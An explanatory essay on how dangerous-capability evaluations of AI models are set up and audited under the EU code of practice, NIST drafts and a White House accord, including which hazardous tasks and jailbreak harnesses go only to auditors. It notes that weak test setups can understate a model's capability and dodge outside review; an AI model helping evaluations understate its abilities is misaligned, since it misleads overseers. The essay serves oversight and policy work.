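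The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring strong elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods to keep tests from underestimating their models. These methods must match both what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The code's examples include changing the harness, tools, prompts and amount of computation, and training the model further.

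This largely describes the search for the strongest realistic setup. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows some flexibility, saying that signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. That would fit a design in which models far below a threshold get a simpler test.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires evaluations by independent outsiders unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so a more capable model could seem similar to the older one if it ran in a weaker setup, and avoid outside testing. Testing both models in the same setup would make this exemption easier to check.

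The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office could ask for a full setup record as part of that process.

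American guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton researchers, says that agents raise further questions of reliability and draws on their own research into the subject.

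In July 2026, the international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) that excludes agent evaluations from its scope. The document says that many of its practices still apply to them, but that harness design and test environment configuration need more detailed treatment. For that, it refers readers to sources such as NIST's draft and METR's example protocol for testing agents.

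The US government also has a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Officials finished it by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish it. In a letter on 9 September, ARI (2026) and other advocates urged the administration to release the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether it requires strong elicitation or comparable setups.

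The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, adds outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The controls include monitoring models' capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An auditor assessing whether that monitoring works would have good reason to examine the test setup.

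The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a common setup, with outside evaluators involved so that the companies don't choose the test alone.

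### What could go to auditors alone

Publishing everything about a dangerous-capability test could help someone cause harm. A biology task and its reference solution might explain how to overcome a problem in making a weapon. Attackers could use a harness that gets around a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the public report.

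Several developers already share many details of their tests with selected outside organisations, such as national AI institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A standard would need to specify what developers may leave out of the public report. They could share hazardous tasks, reference solutions, full transcripts and working jailbreaks only with auditors. They could usually still publish the number of tasks and trials, token budget, resource limits, general types of tools, active safeguards, and scores in both the common setup and the best one.

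Developers could also publish digests of the secret files, since a digest identifies a file without revealing its contents. Suppose a company releases a model and, at the same time, publishes the digest of an archive containing its tasks, images and transcripts. An auditor who receives the archive six months later can recalculate the digest. If it matches, the company hasn't replaced a faulty task or removed an awkward transcript since the release. The digest can't show that the archive was originally complete, so the auditor would also need to compare the archive with the company's records of its runs.

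Secrecy can also keep test answers out of training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. There, the evaluator keeps the tasks secret from the developer, which protects the test from memorisation. But the developer can't check whether a task is broken, so someone else has to check the tasks.

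Outside researchers found many of the faults in public coding benchmarks because they could inspect the tasks and run them. Secret tests probably contain similar faults, and only people with access can find them. Auditors therefore need permission, and enough time and computing power, to run the tests, try other harnesses and read transcripts. They should state publicly which of these they did, because an auditor who only read the company's summary can't confirm that the test worked.
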